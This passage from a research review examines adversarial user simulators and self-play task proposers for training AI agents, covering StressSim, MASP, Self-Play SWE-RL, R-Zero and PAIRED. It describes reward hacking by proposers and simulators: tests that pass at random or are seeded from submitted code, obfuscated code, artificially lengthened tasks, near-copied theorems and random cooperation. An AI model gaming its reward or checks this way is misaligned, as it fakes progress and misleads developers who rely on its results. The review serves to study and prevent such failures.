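Mistakes also become more common as tasks get longer. For the best simulator in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, 36.6% of conversations were valid with five pieces of information to convey and 12.6% with seven, though unnatural wording also counted against it.

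Sharma and colleagues found signs of a trade-off between making the agent fail and keeping conversations valid, even with a short search, a fixed goal and a cooperative model. When they reduced their penalty for invalid conversations from 10 to 2, the agent's pass^4 fell from 0.420 to 0.340, and the share of conversations valid on the first attempt fell from 98% to 90%. With 50 tasks per benchmark, the drop in validity is about four conversations. Even the weaker penalty outweighed anything the simulator could gain from making the agent fail.

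## Does rewarding moderate difficulty instead prevent this?

The usual fix is to give the adversary no reward, or a penalty, when every attempt at a task fails, and the highest reward when only a few succeed. This works against a simulated user that always makes the task impossible, but not against one that makes success a matter of chance. It can also still reward difficulty that teaches the agent nothing useful.

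The evidence comes from self-play on code and mathematics, where one model, the proposer, sets tasks and another, the solver, attempts them. These experiments didn't train simulated users, so we can only infer how their results apply to conversation.

### A reward that peaks at a few successes

*Absolute Zero* (2025) trained a model on coding tasks that the model set for itself, and aimed to reward the tasks it would learn most from. The reward for proposing a task was one minus the model's solve rate on it, or zero if the model never solved it. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun et al., 2026) adapted this reward to software bugs.

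In Self-Play SWE-RL, one language model plays both roles. As proposer, it breaks a working codebase, weakens the tests that would reveal the bug, and supplies a script for running the full tests. As solver, it sees which tests the repair must satisfy and tries to fix the code. If s is the share of attempts that pass every test, the proposer's reward is:

- −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic checks
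- −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1
- 1 − 1.8s if s is anywhere in between

The automatic checks run the code to confirm, for example, that the tests pass on the original codebase, that some fail once the bug is in place, and that every file the proposer changed contributes to the failure.

The solver usually makes eight attempts at each bug. One success in eight earns the proposer 0.775, the highest reward available, but the proposer can't choose the number of successes. It can only choose a task with some true solve rate p, and chance does the rest. At p = 0.05, all eight attempts fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸) and the proposer gets the penalty. At p = 0.2, they all fail 17% of the time. Averaging over every possible number of successes gives:

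expected reward = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸

| True solve rate | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −0.80 |
| 0.05 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 17% | 0.34 |
| 0.26 | 9% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | almost 0% | −0.44 |

Wei and colleagues put the best solve rate at around 0.2. The formula peaks at 0.26, but the proposer loses little reward by aiming slightly lower. The peak depends on the number of attempts, not on the size of the penalty, which is set at 0.8. With 64 attempts, a proposer could aim for a solve rate of about 0.06 and still get a few successes on average.

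### Making success random

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues describe how a capable proposer could reach the solve rate that earns the most reward without setting a real problem. It could write a test that passes at random with probability p, whatever the solver submits. The solver can't improve its odds, so it learns nothing, and the proposer keeps earning the maximum reward.

Wei and colleagues also consider ways to forbid this. If a test must give the same result every time, the proposer can compute a pseudo-random number from the text of the submitted code. Each solution then always passes or always fails, regardless of its quality. If the original code must pass, the proposer can write the test to make an exception for that code. Even a proposer that can't change the tests could put the random failure into the codebase and obfuscate all the code so that the solver can't find what to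 repair.

Repeated runs would catch only the crudest version, a test that passes or fails at random. If such a test passes 26% of the time, two runs would agree, and so miss the problem, in 62% of cases. Eight runs would all agree only 9% of the time. But a test that used the submitted code as its random seed would give the same code the same result every time.

Wei and colleagues describe these strategies as theoretical and don't report that their proposer used them. They add that even a very intelligent proposer might not find them if it didn't understand the game it was playing. In practice, 150 steps of training raised the base model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

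In conversation, a simulated user who decides whether the agent succeeded could do the same thing by accepting about one result in five, regardless of quality. A simulated customer might thank the agent for one correct exchange and complain about the next four, even though all five were identical. The agent's solve rate would be 0.2, and the simulator would earn close to the maximum reward.

With a database comparison, the user no longer judges whether the agent succeeded. Sharma and colleagues, for example, compute success from the state of the system, both for the whole task and for each required sub-task. But a user could still cooperate at random. Suppose the agent always succeeds when the customer gives their name and zip code, and the customer does so in only one in four conversations. The solve rate is 0.25, close to the best target, although three of the four conversations are invalid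 failures. This is easier for a simulated user than for a proposer of coding tasks, because the user can behave differently in every conversation, while the proposer has to write one task before the solver's eight attempts begin.

The drift penalty, which keeps a simulator close to its starting behaviour, gives only partial protection. Suppose the simulator usually plays a fair user but has a 1% chance of playing a random one, who keeps the agent's solve rate at 26% for all eight conversations. If the agent succeeds with the fair user 40% of the time, the random user earns 0.12 more reward than the fair one, and training at λ = 0.1 raises the random user's share only to about 3%. If the agent's success rate with the fair user rises to 80%, the random user earns 0.81 more and its share reaches 97%. A user who always makes the task impossible would almost disappear in both cases.

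A fair user who keeps the agent at the same solve rate would earn as much reward as the random one. However, the simulator would have to find new fair difficulties whenever the agent learned to handle the old ones, while the random user never has to change.

### Difficulty that is real but useless

In the second strategy in Wei and colleagues' appendix, which requires no control over the tests, the proposer finds one thing that makes tasks harder and keeps increasing it. If long multiplication is difficult for the solver, the proposer can add digits until the solve rate falls to the target, then add more when the solver improves, so that the solver practises only long multiplication.

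Chaining tasks together has the same effect. If the solver completes each part of a task 80% of the time and must complete them all, its solve rate on a six-part task is about 26%. When the solver improves to 90% per part, the proposer needs thirteen parts to keep the solve rate near 26%, and at 95% it needs twenty-six.

A simulated customer could do this by asking for more and more changes to an order. Each conversation would be valid, since a good enough agent could make every change correctly. If the only check were whether the agent could have succeeded, every conversation would pass, even though the agent would be practising only long orders.

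Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on large and varied collections of real code, keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, and stopping self-play before it reaches these strategies. Their experiments also cast doubt on how much the solve-rate reward contributes. They trained another version in which the proposer earned 1 for any bug that passed the automatic checks and −1 for any that didn't. This reward ignored the solve rate, but the solver performed almost the same. They suspect that a single noisy number provides little information about what makes a bug difficult. If so, a short run might avoid the random-failure strategy partly because the proposer learns little from its reward.

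Narrowing has appeared in R-Zero, a self-play system for reasoning questions whose reward peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) reran R-Zero and tracked its questions in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*. Their measure of the variety of word pairs fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps, and later rose only because the questions had become extremely long. They concluded that the questions became harder mainly by getting longer, without requiring deeper reasoning. Their own system used the same difficulty reward but showed the proposer a few human-written questions, and it kept length and variety stable.

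Another weakness of R-Zero is that it has no independent source of correct answers, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) points out that the accuracy of these majority answers fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds of R-Zero's training. A solve rate of one half may therefore come from a hard question or from an unclear one that produces scattered guesses.

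Selvendran and Zhang added a reward for questions on which three solvers disagreed. After one round, the resulting solver gained 1.34 points on average on competition mathematics and lost 0.60 on grade-school problems. This reward addresses the quirks of a single solver, but three solvers could also disagree because a question has no clear answer. Simulated users could similarly each be tested against several agents, but one that approved work at random could still pass.

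### What happened without a quality judge

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than most earlier work and recorded what the proposer learned to write. They aimed to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every proof, so neither model could fake a success.

For each target the solver hadn't yet proved, the proposer wrote a related theorem that was meant to be easier. The solver made eight attempts at it. The proposer's difficulty reward was zero if all eight failed or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise, it was one minus the solve rate.

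Bailey and colleagues multiplied this reward by a score from a third model, the Guide. It rated each theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it contained redundant premises (0 or 1):

Guide score = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The score couldn't fall below zero, and any theorem with a complexity of 3 or 4 received zero. A conclusion made of several unrelated alternatives, such as "A or B or C", had a complexity in this range.

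When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, over 80% of the proposer's theorems eventually ended in such alternatives, compared with under 10% of the targets. The theorems' conclusions also grew to almost ten times the length of those in the targets. For one target about the sides of a triangle, the proposer with the Guide wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which is one of the cases a full proof needs. Without the Guide, it wrote a convoluted list of alternatives.

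Without a Guide, the proposer produced far more theorems that the solver could learn to prove, but the extra practice didn't help with the targets. The zero reward for unsolved tasks had stopped the proposer from posing impossible theorems, but it made them artificially difficult instead.

The Guide had a modest effect on the solver. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the training results and projected that the solver would eventually prove 67.1% of the targets with the Guide and 65.5% without it. The projections vary by about 1.1 points depending on which data are fitted, so the gap isn't much larger than the uncertainty. However, the run with the Guide was ahead throughout training.

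The difficulty reward still had some value. A proposer trained without the Guide did better than an untrained one, because the solver soon learned to prove everything the untrained one wrote. Both did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets. A proposer that had no Guide and never saw the targets did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, although it too wrote many difficult theorems.

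Bailey and colleagues wrote the Guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they read the generated theorems and noted their flaws. The Guide therefore penalised tricks they had already seen. Developers of a simulated user might also need to watch it exploit its reward before they could tell a judge what to look for.

The experiment also showed that a moderate-difficulty reward can stop working altogether. With a different training method, the solver's eight attempts at each theorem became almost identical, so they tended to all succeed or all fail. The proposer then received almost no reward and stopped learning.

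Proposers can also exploit a reward that measures usefulness directly. *CompassPlay* (2026) used the same 3,323 targets and rewarded a new theorem if training on it would change the solver's parameters in a similar direction to training on a theorem the solver had already proved. The proposer could see that earlier theorem, and by the 75th round 96% of its eligible theorems were near copies. Multiplying the reward by a novelty score reduced copying to below 0.5%. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 targets, compared with 2,010 under a plain difficulty reward, but each figure comes from a single run.

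Some systems check quality separately from difficulty. *SCOPE* (2026), which applies self-play to open-ended questions about documents, discards tasks on which the solver's average score is below 0.2 or above 0.8. It also discards any task that fails quality checks, even if its difficulty is in the right range.

### Filtering tasks or improving the reward

A developer can remove bad tasks before training, or keep them and try to reward the solver more accurately. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches using a proposer that wrote short Python programs and a solver that predicted their output. Their filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They rewarded the solver either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts.

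Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language in which every valid program has exactly one output. The table shows the solver's accuracy after training, as a range where they tried two ways of checking the proposer's answers.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 0.14 | 0.53 |
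| On | Matches true output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agrees with its other attempts | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | Matches true output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agrees with its other attempts | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

The solver improved with the filter on, even when its reward ignored the true answer. Without the filter, accuracy on Python collapsed whether or not the reward used the true answer. The proposer had started writing programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or side effects, so checking against one recorded output gave the solver little useful feedback. The proposer couldn't do this in the artificial language, which doesn't allow ambiguous programs. There, a solver rewarded for true answers stayed near its starting accuracy without the filter.

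The ambiguous Python programs resemble the random-failure strategy, since the solver's success depended partly on chance. But Pu and colleagues gave the proposer a reward of one minus the solve rate, with no penalty when every attempt failed, so their results don't show how often a proposer would write such programs under a moderate-difficulty reward. The results still show that an accurate reward for the solver isn't enough when the tasks have no stable answer.

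For simulated users, the equivalent filter would be a validity check that discards bad conversations before the agent or the simulator trains on them. This check will make mistakes, because running a program twice can't establish that a customer behaved reasonably. Pu and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by letting through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed, while rewarding the solver for agreement. When 5% got through, the solver's accuracy on new tasks barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668, but the gap between its reward and its true accuracy during training grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new tasks was still 0.651 at 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%.

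Loosening the filter moderately didn't give the solver more to train on. With the strict filter, fewer than 1% of the proposer's programs entered the training pool late in training, and the share stayed about the same when Pu and colleagues let through up to 20% of the failed programs. They concluded that the system's separate selection of programs by difficulty, not the filter, limited the share. They also relaxed the filter to 5% after 150 strict steps, once training had stabilised. By step 500, the solver's accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the filter stayed strict.

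## What happened when user simulators were optimised against agents?

Agents failed more often when researchers optimised simulated users against them. No published experiment shows these users collapsing into constant refusal or nonsense, but nearly all of them also penalised such behaviour. One system did train users on resistance alone for some of its tasks, and several of those users became easier to deal with.

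### How StressSim searches for a difficult customer

StressSim, the prompt-search system built by Sharma and colleagues, splits the simulated customer into three parts. A goal tracker breaks the customer's goal into sub-goals and marks each one as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error. A planner uses the goal, the tracker and the conversation so far to choose which facts the customer gives next, what it asks, what tone it takes, whether it makes a deliberate mistake and whether it leaves. An utterance generator turns this plan into a message without access to the rest of the conversation. The small model GPT-5.4-nano runs all three parts.

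The search changes only the planner's instructions. For each task, it looks for the instructions that make one particular agent do worst. The instructions can describe tactics, such as mentioning a requirement late, but they can't contain facts from the task.

Language-model judges check whether the customer conveyed every required fact and behaved acceptably. The validity indicator C is 1 if the conversation passes every check and 0 if it fails any. The search then tries to maximise:

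score = −(share of sub-tasks the agent completed) − β × (1 − C)

A valid conversation scored between −1, when the agent completed everything, and 0, when it completed nothing. The penalty weight β was 5 in the main experiments, so an invalid conversation scored −5 at best.

The search begins with a seed instruction and several variants written by a language model. It tries each instruction in a conversation with the agent and keeps the best-scoring valid ones as parents. The language model then rewrites the parents, given their scores, the sub-goals the agent failed, any validity problems and excerpts from the conversation. After 20 conversations, the search returns the best instruction found for that task.

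### How much harder the customers became

Sharma and colleagues used 50 tasks each from τ-bench's retail domain, τ-bench's airline domain, and MultiWOZ, a benchmark of travel tasks such as booking restaurants and trains. They collected five valid conversations per task, throwing out invalid ones and retrying up to 15 times. They also recorded first-attempt validity, the share of conversations that the judges accepted without a retry.

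Replacing an ordinary simulated customer with StressSim lowered Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass^4 on the retail tasks by 69%, from 0.320 to 0.100. First-attempt validity was 96% with the ordinary customer and 100% with StressSim. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass^4 fell by 62%, from 0.296 to 0.112.

These drops look larger than the change in the average solve rate, which fell from 0.588 to 0.384 for Gemini and from 0.480 to 0.332 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is because, with five conversations per task, pass^4 scores a task 1 if the agent completes it all five times, 0.2 if it completes it four times, and 0 otherwise. If an agent used to succeed every time and now succeeds three times out of five, its score for that task falls from 1 to 0.

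Gemini could still complete many of the tasks. Its pass@4 fell only from 0.788 to 0.668, whereas it would have fallen to zero if StressSim had made every task impossible.

Lengthening the search from 10 to 20 conversations per task lowered Gemini's pass^4 on retail from 0.168 to 0.100. Going to 40 didn't lower pass^4 further, but pass@4 fell from 0.668 to 0.568, probably because Gemini now failed about five more of the 50 tasks on all four attempts. Either a fair but very hard customer or an impossible one that the judges failed to recognise could cause this. First-attempt validity stayed at 100% throughout.

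StressSim had little effect where the agent was already doing badly. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-nano solved 9.6% of conversations with the ordinary customer and 10.4% with StressSim. Sharma and colleagues ran every model with low reasoning effort to save money, so agents might do better against StressSim with higher effort.

### What tactics did the search find?

To find out what the optimised instructions had in common, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5.5 extract the tactics from them. They grouped similar tactics and counted how many instructions used each type.

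| Tactic | MultiWOZ | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a fact, condition or later request until a certain point | 48% | 34% |
| Referring to something said earlier instead of repeating it | 50% | 0% |
| Asking for an option by its rank or by comparison with others | 36% | 0% |
| Testing whether the agent confuses reference numbers, or treats an available action as a completed one | 24% | 8% |
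| Asking for several items or actions that the agent must keep apart or match up | 0% | 18% |
| Changing or withholding consent just before the agent acts | 6% | 14% |
| Making requests in an order where an early action blocks a later one | 0% | 8% |
| Using typos, noise or broken-up messages | 10% | 0% |

Staged disclosure, the first tactic in the table, was the only one common on both benchmarks. Garbled language was rare, even though it would be an easy way to confuse an agent. The eight types don't include refusing to cooperate or denying that the agent has finished the work, although a customer could make success impossible by never giving consent.

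A competent agent can still succeed against most of these tactics, including the ordering trap set by Yusuf Rossi's late request for a thermostat.

The percentages are the share of instructions that asked for each tactic, not how often customers used it. The τ-bench column adds up to 82%, so at least 18% of the optimised τ-bench instructions asked for none of the eight tactics.

Sharma and colleagues published three full conversations in which agents failed. In one, a customer asks Kimi K2.6 to return a kettle and a keyboard but not the pet bed from the same order. She wants the refund on her Amex card, accepts PayPal when the agent says Amex isn't possible, and tells it to proceed. The agent says it has submitted the return but never calls the return tool. The customer had provided everything necessary, so this is a genuine agent failure.

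In another, a customer of GPT-5.4-nano books a restaurant for Sunday and then asks, "What time after 16:45 on Monday". She means a train but doesn't say so. The agent moves the restaurant booking to Monday, and she carries on without objecting. The difficulty is valid because a careful agent would have asked what she meant. But a real diner would probably have noticed the changed reservation and given the agent a chance to fix it.

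Blame is harder to assign in the third conversation. A customer with a broken office chair asks GPT-5.4-nano to exchange it for the same item. The agent replies that the replacement has to be a different version, and she chooses a black one. The agent then says it has made that exchange, but its tool call requests the original version. Sharma and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between the customer's choice and the agent's action, but they don't report which chair the benchmark's stored answer required. If it required the original version, the customer was the one who abandoned the goal.

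### Were hand-written customers any easier?

Sharma and colleagues compared StressSim with four of the difficult users Shim and colleagues wrote by hand. The table gives each agent's pass^4 on MultiWOZ, with first-attempt validity in brackets.

| Customer on MultiWOZ | GPT-5.4-nano | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.532 (92%) | 0.820 (94%) | 0.916 (92%) |
| Emotional | 0.512 (88%) | 0.760 (96%) | 0.840 (88%) |
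| Sends fragments | 0.380 (98%) | 0.640 (96%) | 0.920 (92%) |
| Goes off topic | 0.448 (92%) | 0.780 (94%) | 0.860 (86%) |
| Asks for unavailable services | 0.044 (80%) | 0.208 (84%) | 0.160 (98%) |
| StressSim | 0.168 (96%) | 0.384 (94%) | 0.620 (100%) |

The customer who asked for unavailable services hurt all three agents far more than StressSim did, while the emotional customer made little difference. Sharma and colleagues note that the unavailable-service customer had lower validity, citing 80% and 84%. Lower validity can't explain Gemini's result, because the judges accepted 98% of first attempts and pass^4 was still only 0.160. Gemini's pass@4 with this customer was 0.960, slightly higher than with the ordinary one, so the extra requests made success unreliable without making the tasks impossible.

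StressSim may have missed the tactic of adding requests because its search had to keep the goal fixed, and one of its published instructions to the planner was not to add new demands. The search therefore found the worst customer within a fairly narrow range, rather than the worst of all valid customers.

StressSim did better on τ-bench retail:

| Customer on τ-bench retail | GPT-5.4-nano | Kimi K2.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
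|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.076 (86%) | 0.320 (90%) | 0.320 (96%) |
| Emotional | 0.064 (46%) | 0.168 (94%) | 0.392 (92%) |
| Sends fragments | 0.052 (64%) | 0.168 (74%) | 0.144 (92%) |
| Goes off topic | 0.120 (50%) | 0.180 (60%) | 0.296 (66%) |
| Asks for unavailable services | 0.044 (64%) | 0.200 (96%) | 0.200 (80%) |
| StressSim | 0.000 (90%) | 0.000 (92%) | 0.100 (100%) |

Every agent had its lowest pass^4 with StressSim, but not always its lowest average solve rate. GPT-5.4-nano solved 24.0% of its valid conversations with StressSim, but only 17.6% with the customer who sent fragments.

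The judges accepted 46% of the emotional customer's first attempts with GPT-5.4-nano and 94% with Kimi K2.6, so first-attempt validity depends on the agent as well as the customer. StressSim also had an advantage in validity over the hand-written customers, because its search received feedback from the validity check, while the hand-written customers were not revised. It tailored its instructions to each agent, and they mostly lost their effect when Sharma and colleagues tried them on a stronger agent.

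### What the penalty sweep leaves open

The penalty comparison mentioned earlier used Kimi K2.6 on MultiWOZ. Lowering β from 10 to 2 reduced both pass^4 and first-attempt validity. The main experiment, with β at 5, falls between the two settings on both measures, with a pass^4 of 0.384 and first-attempt validity of 94%.

The published search procedure limits how much β could have caused this apparently steady trade-off. It scores each candidate instruction on a single conversation. A valid conversation always scores at least −1, and an invalid one scores at most −β. Any β above 1 therefore ranks every valid candidate above every invalid one, and the ranking is the same at 2 as at 10. β could still have affected the results through the model that rewrites the instructions, because that model is given the scores. Otherwise, the differences may be chance.

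Sharma and colleagues don't report a run with β = 0, so we don't know what StressSim does without the penalty. Even that run would keep some restraints, because the search chooses only valid candidates as parents and the rewriting model is instructed to keep the customer natural and committed to the goal. An unconstrained test would have to remove those restraints too, and report invalid conversations instead of replacing them.

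### Training a user to resist

MASP, built by Liu and colleagues, goes beyond prompt search and trains the user model itself. The agents' tasks are persuading someone to donate to charity, supporting someone in distress, responding with empathy and negotiating a price with a seller, none of which involves calling tools. A language model checks the conversation for success after each exchange, and the conversation stops after eight exchanges.

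The user's reward depends on an estimate of its state of mind. A separate model, which doesn't change during this training, reads the conversation and estimates the user's beliefs, desires and intentions, along with receptivity, confidence and mood. Liu and colleagues define a target state for each task, such as trusting the charity and intending to donate now. They measure progress, s, from 0 at the user's starting point to about 1 at the target. After each turn, the user receives:

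reward = −(change in s) + w × q

Here q is 1 if a judge rates the reply as rational given the user's state of mind, −1 if irrational, and 0 if the judge's answer is unusable. The first part rewards the user for resisting. The second is meant to stop the user from rejecting everything, which Liu and colleagues call unrealistic.

In the charity task, w was 0.5. Ignoring a small discount for later turns, a user who moves all the way to the target loses about 1 in reward. Giving one irrational reply instead of a rational one also lowers its reward by 1. A user who refused every argument for no reason would therefore lose much more than it gained, provided the judge marked the refusals as irrational.

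The agent and the user simulator took turns training with GRPO, starting from versions that imitated human conversations. A drift penalty kept both close to those versions. The table compares the original imitation simulator with the GRPO-trained one, using two agents based on the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B.

| Task | Weight on rationality (w) | Agent | Success with imitation user | Success with trained user |
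|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 0.5 | MASP | 85.9% | 78.8% |
| Charity | 0.5 | Imitation | 61.6% | 57.6% |
| Emotional support | 0 | MASP | 99.0% | 100% |
| Emotional support | 0 | Imitation | 46.7% | 39.0% |
| Empathy | 0 | MASP | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| Empathy | 0 | Imitation | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Price negotiation | 0 | MASP | 62.1% | 68.9% |
| Price negotiation | 0 | Imitation | 55.8% | 64.6% |

In the charity task, training made the user moderately harder but left many conversations winnable. The agent's success during training also rose over the three rounds that Liu and colleagues report, from 45% to 55% to 71%, which couldn't have happened if the user had made every conversation impossible.

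The trained charity user refused at least three times in 20 of the 21 conversations that the MASP agent failed. Liu and colleagues trace many of these failures to the agent, which sometimes kept asking for money after the user had explained that they couldn't afford it. They don't publish an example of a user who refuses regardless of what the agent says.

Liu and colleagues also don't test the charity user without its rationality score, so the score's effect there is unknown. In their listed training settings, w is zero for the other three tasks, so those users were rewarded only for resisting, with the drift penalty as the main restraint. These runs come close to training on failure alone, but they don't directly test the rationality score, because no run on those tasks included it.

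The users trained only to resist didn't consistently become harder for agents. Liu and colleagues tested six agents on each task. In emotional support, the trained user was easier than the imitation user for four agents, equally easy for one and harder for one. In price negotiation, it was easier for five of the six. The empathy task was the only one in which it was harder for all six.

The trained seller behaved strangely by giving in to the agent. Liu and colleagues report that the seller's replies were mostly rational in about 42% of the MASP agent's successful deals with the imitation seller, but in only 11% of those with the trained seller. This measure covers only successful conversations, so it wouldn't show whether the trained seller also refused irrationally in failed ones.

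One possible explanation is that the reward measured the seller's apparent state of mind rather than the deal. A seller could earn reward by sounding unmoved and still accept the buyer's price. A reward of one minus the agent's success rate would not have allowed this, so the result doesn't rule out a collapse into refusal under such a reward.

Against the trained charity user, MASP's own agent succeeded in 78.8% of conversations and the imitation agent in 57.6%. But MASP's agent also had hand-written help during testing with warming up the user and choosing when to ask for a donation. Without that help, it succeeded in 62.6% of conversations, five more out of 99 than the imitation agent. Fewer of its conversations ended in a rational success than the imitation agent's, at 39.4% compared with 45.5%.

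### Adapting the user without rewarding failure

A training system can also make simulated users harder to deal with without rewarding them when the agent fails. In *EAU*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a coding agent in charge of training. This supervisor, usually Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, reads the conversations and training statistics and can change the simulated user, the task environment, the rewards or the training settings mid-run.

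To make users easier to control, Cai and colleagues combined an ordinary language-model user with one that follows explicit rules. The supervisor can change how many facts the rule-based user reveals per reply or how often it volunteers information. The supervisor can increase difficulty only after the agent's recent success rate in training reaches 80%. This requirement blocked four attempts to change the limit on conversation length.

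Cai and colleagues published a log of two runs on ColBench, where the agent has to write a Python function from an incomplete description and can ask a simulated user for details. Most of the recorded changes to the user didn't help. When the supervisor let the user reveal three facts per reply instead of one, the user gave away the reference solution in long messages. When the user volunteered information more often, one training measure of success rose, but the share of turns in which the agent asked a question fell from 40% to 26%. The supervisor reversed both changes.

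The log also contains a serious case of invalid difficulty unrelated to a failure reward. One setting required the agent to ask a minimum number of questions, but the program didn't count turns in which the agent both asked and answered something. This bug deadlocked 41% of conversations until the supervisor fixed it.

EAU's final agent passed all the tests on 60.0% of ColBench tasks, compared with 43.9% for the best earlier method. It is unclear how much the adapted users contributed, because the supervisor also changed the rewards and training settings and fixed bugs. Mixing rule-based and language-model users without the supervisor raised the success rate only from 20.0% to 21.3%.

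### Has anyone trained a user on failure alone?

No published experiment appears to have trained a language-model user simulator with the agent's task failure as its only reward. The persona search that Xie and colleagues ran without a validity check came close, but it changed only a written description of the user and did not train the simulator's model.

Other projects train simulated users for different purposes. *UserLM-R1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to teach them to resist manipulation, such as false urgency or appeals to money already spent. Its reward covers staying in character, reasoning well, spotting traps and arguing back, but not whether the agent fails. In *DIAL* (2025), "adversarial" refers to a second model that tries to tell simulated users from real ones, so the simulator learns to be realistic. Training for realism can still make the simulator less agreeable,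 because untrained models playing users of a mental-health chatbot showed aggression or disagreement less often than real people did.

Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, trained an agent together with a population of simulators to stop the agent from exploiting the habits of a single user. This raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 14%.

Two other systems come closer to a pure contest. Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, studied attacks by malicious users on a negotiation agent, before large language models were commonly used to simulate customers. Liu and colleagues describe a 2025 system called GAIA, which treats difficult conversations as a zero-sum game, where the user gains exactly what the agent loses. A negotiator can reasonably want the other side to do badly, but a customer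 exchanging a keyboard also loses out if the agent fails.

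## What did other failure-seeking adversaries learn?

Researchers have given much the same reward to adversaries that build mazes, steer pedestrians, write tasks and play sports against simulated robots. Many of these adversaries had fewer restraints than the user simulators described so far. Several made success impossible. Others won by behaving as no normal opponent would, but exposed a real weakness in the agents.

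### Mazes with no way through

Dennis and colleagues tested their argument about unreachable goals by training an adversary to build mazes. The adversary placed the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls on a grid with 169 free squares. The agent had to find the goal while seeing only a small area around itself. The adversary's reward was the negative of the agent's score, with no penalty for blocking the way to the goal.

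This adversary built mazes whose goals the agent couldn't reach, although Dennis and colleagues don't report how many. Agents trained against it learned to solve paths about as long as those solved by agents trained on random mazes. In two difficult human-designed mazes, the adversary-trained agents reached the goal in 10% and 0% of trials, while agents trained on random mazes never did.

Dennis and colleagues then changed the reward. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent called the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes. The adversary earns the difference between their results, known as regret:

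regret ≈ antagonist's best score − agent's average score

If a maze has no way through, both agents score zero and so does the adversary. Faster solutions score higher, so the adversary scores highest with the easiest maze that only the antagonist can solve. Agents trained this way solved the two hand-designed mazes in 40% and 18% of trials. With the hopping robot, the PAIRED adversary also kept the task solvable at full strength.

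Regret works only if some early tasks are solvable. In another version, the adversary moved through the grid square by square and chose what to put in each. Agents then learned to solve mazes with paths of only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the main version. Dennis and colleagues suspect that the untrained adversary's mazes were mostly impossible, so neither agent learned anything and regret stayed at zero. This should matter less for a simulated user built on a language model, because the model is mostly cooperative before training.

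*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) found a different problem. PAIRED's adversary could place up to 25 walls but soon used far fewer, leaving the mazes almost empty. Two modified versions of PAIRED helped correct this.

A developer could apply regret to simulated users by having two agents serve the same customer. But unlike a maze, which is fixed before either agent enters it, a customer responds to each agent separately, so the simulator could learn to recognise the antagonist's writing style and cooperate only with that agent.

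A simulator could also earn regret by chance. Suppose two identical agents each have four conversations with a customer who has a 37% chance of providing identification in each one. The antagonist's best score averages 1 − 0.63⁴, or about 0.84, while the other agent's average score is 0.37. The simulator earns the difference, about 0.47, even though the agents are equally good.

### Pedestrians who walk into cars

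Adaptive stress testing is a method for finding the most likely way a system could fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif et al., 2019) applied it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The adversary controlled how the pedestrians moved and how much error the car's sensors made. Its reward was 0 for a collision and −10,000 or less if the simulation ended without one. At each step before that, it received a small penalty for unlikely movements or sensor errors.

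This set-up is more like a user simulator than the mazes are. A pedestrian represents a person with their own purpose, and the penalty for unlikely movements works much like the drift penalty.

Koren and colleagues tried three starting arrangements. In two, the adversary steered a pedestrian into the car, and the pedestrian was to blame. In the other, the car was to blame because it ignored people until they stepped off the curb, which left it little time to brake. The car's designers could learn what to fix only from that crash. The researchers attribute the other two to their definition of failure, which counted every collision.

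The penalty for unlikely behaviour was too small to prevent those crashes. In the crashes that reinforcement learning found, these penalties totalled 62 and 52, while the penalty for not causing a crash was at least 10,000. The penalty for unlikely behaviour could therefore influence which crash the adversary chose, but not whether it caused one. StressSim's search, by contrast, ranks every valid conversation above every invalid one, whether or not the agent fails.

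The penalty also depended on a crude model of how people walk, in which holding a steady course was the most likely behaviour wherever the car was. A pedestrian who kept walking into the path of a car received almost no penalty, although many real people would have stopped.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, studied a version with two cars and two pedestrians. They counted a failure when the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or the other car. They searched for 25 failures with a reward much like the one Koren and colleagues used. In all 25, the lead car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian came up to it.

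They then gave the search extra reward for failures in which the cars and pedestrians took different paths from those it had already found.

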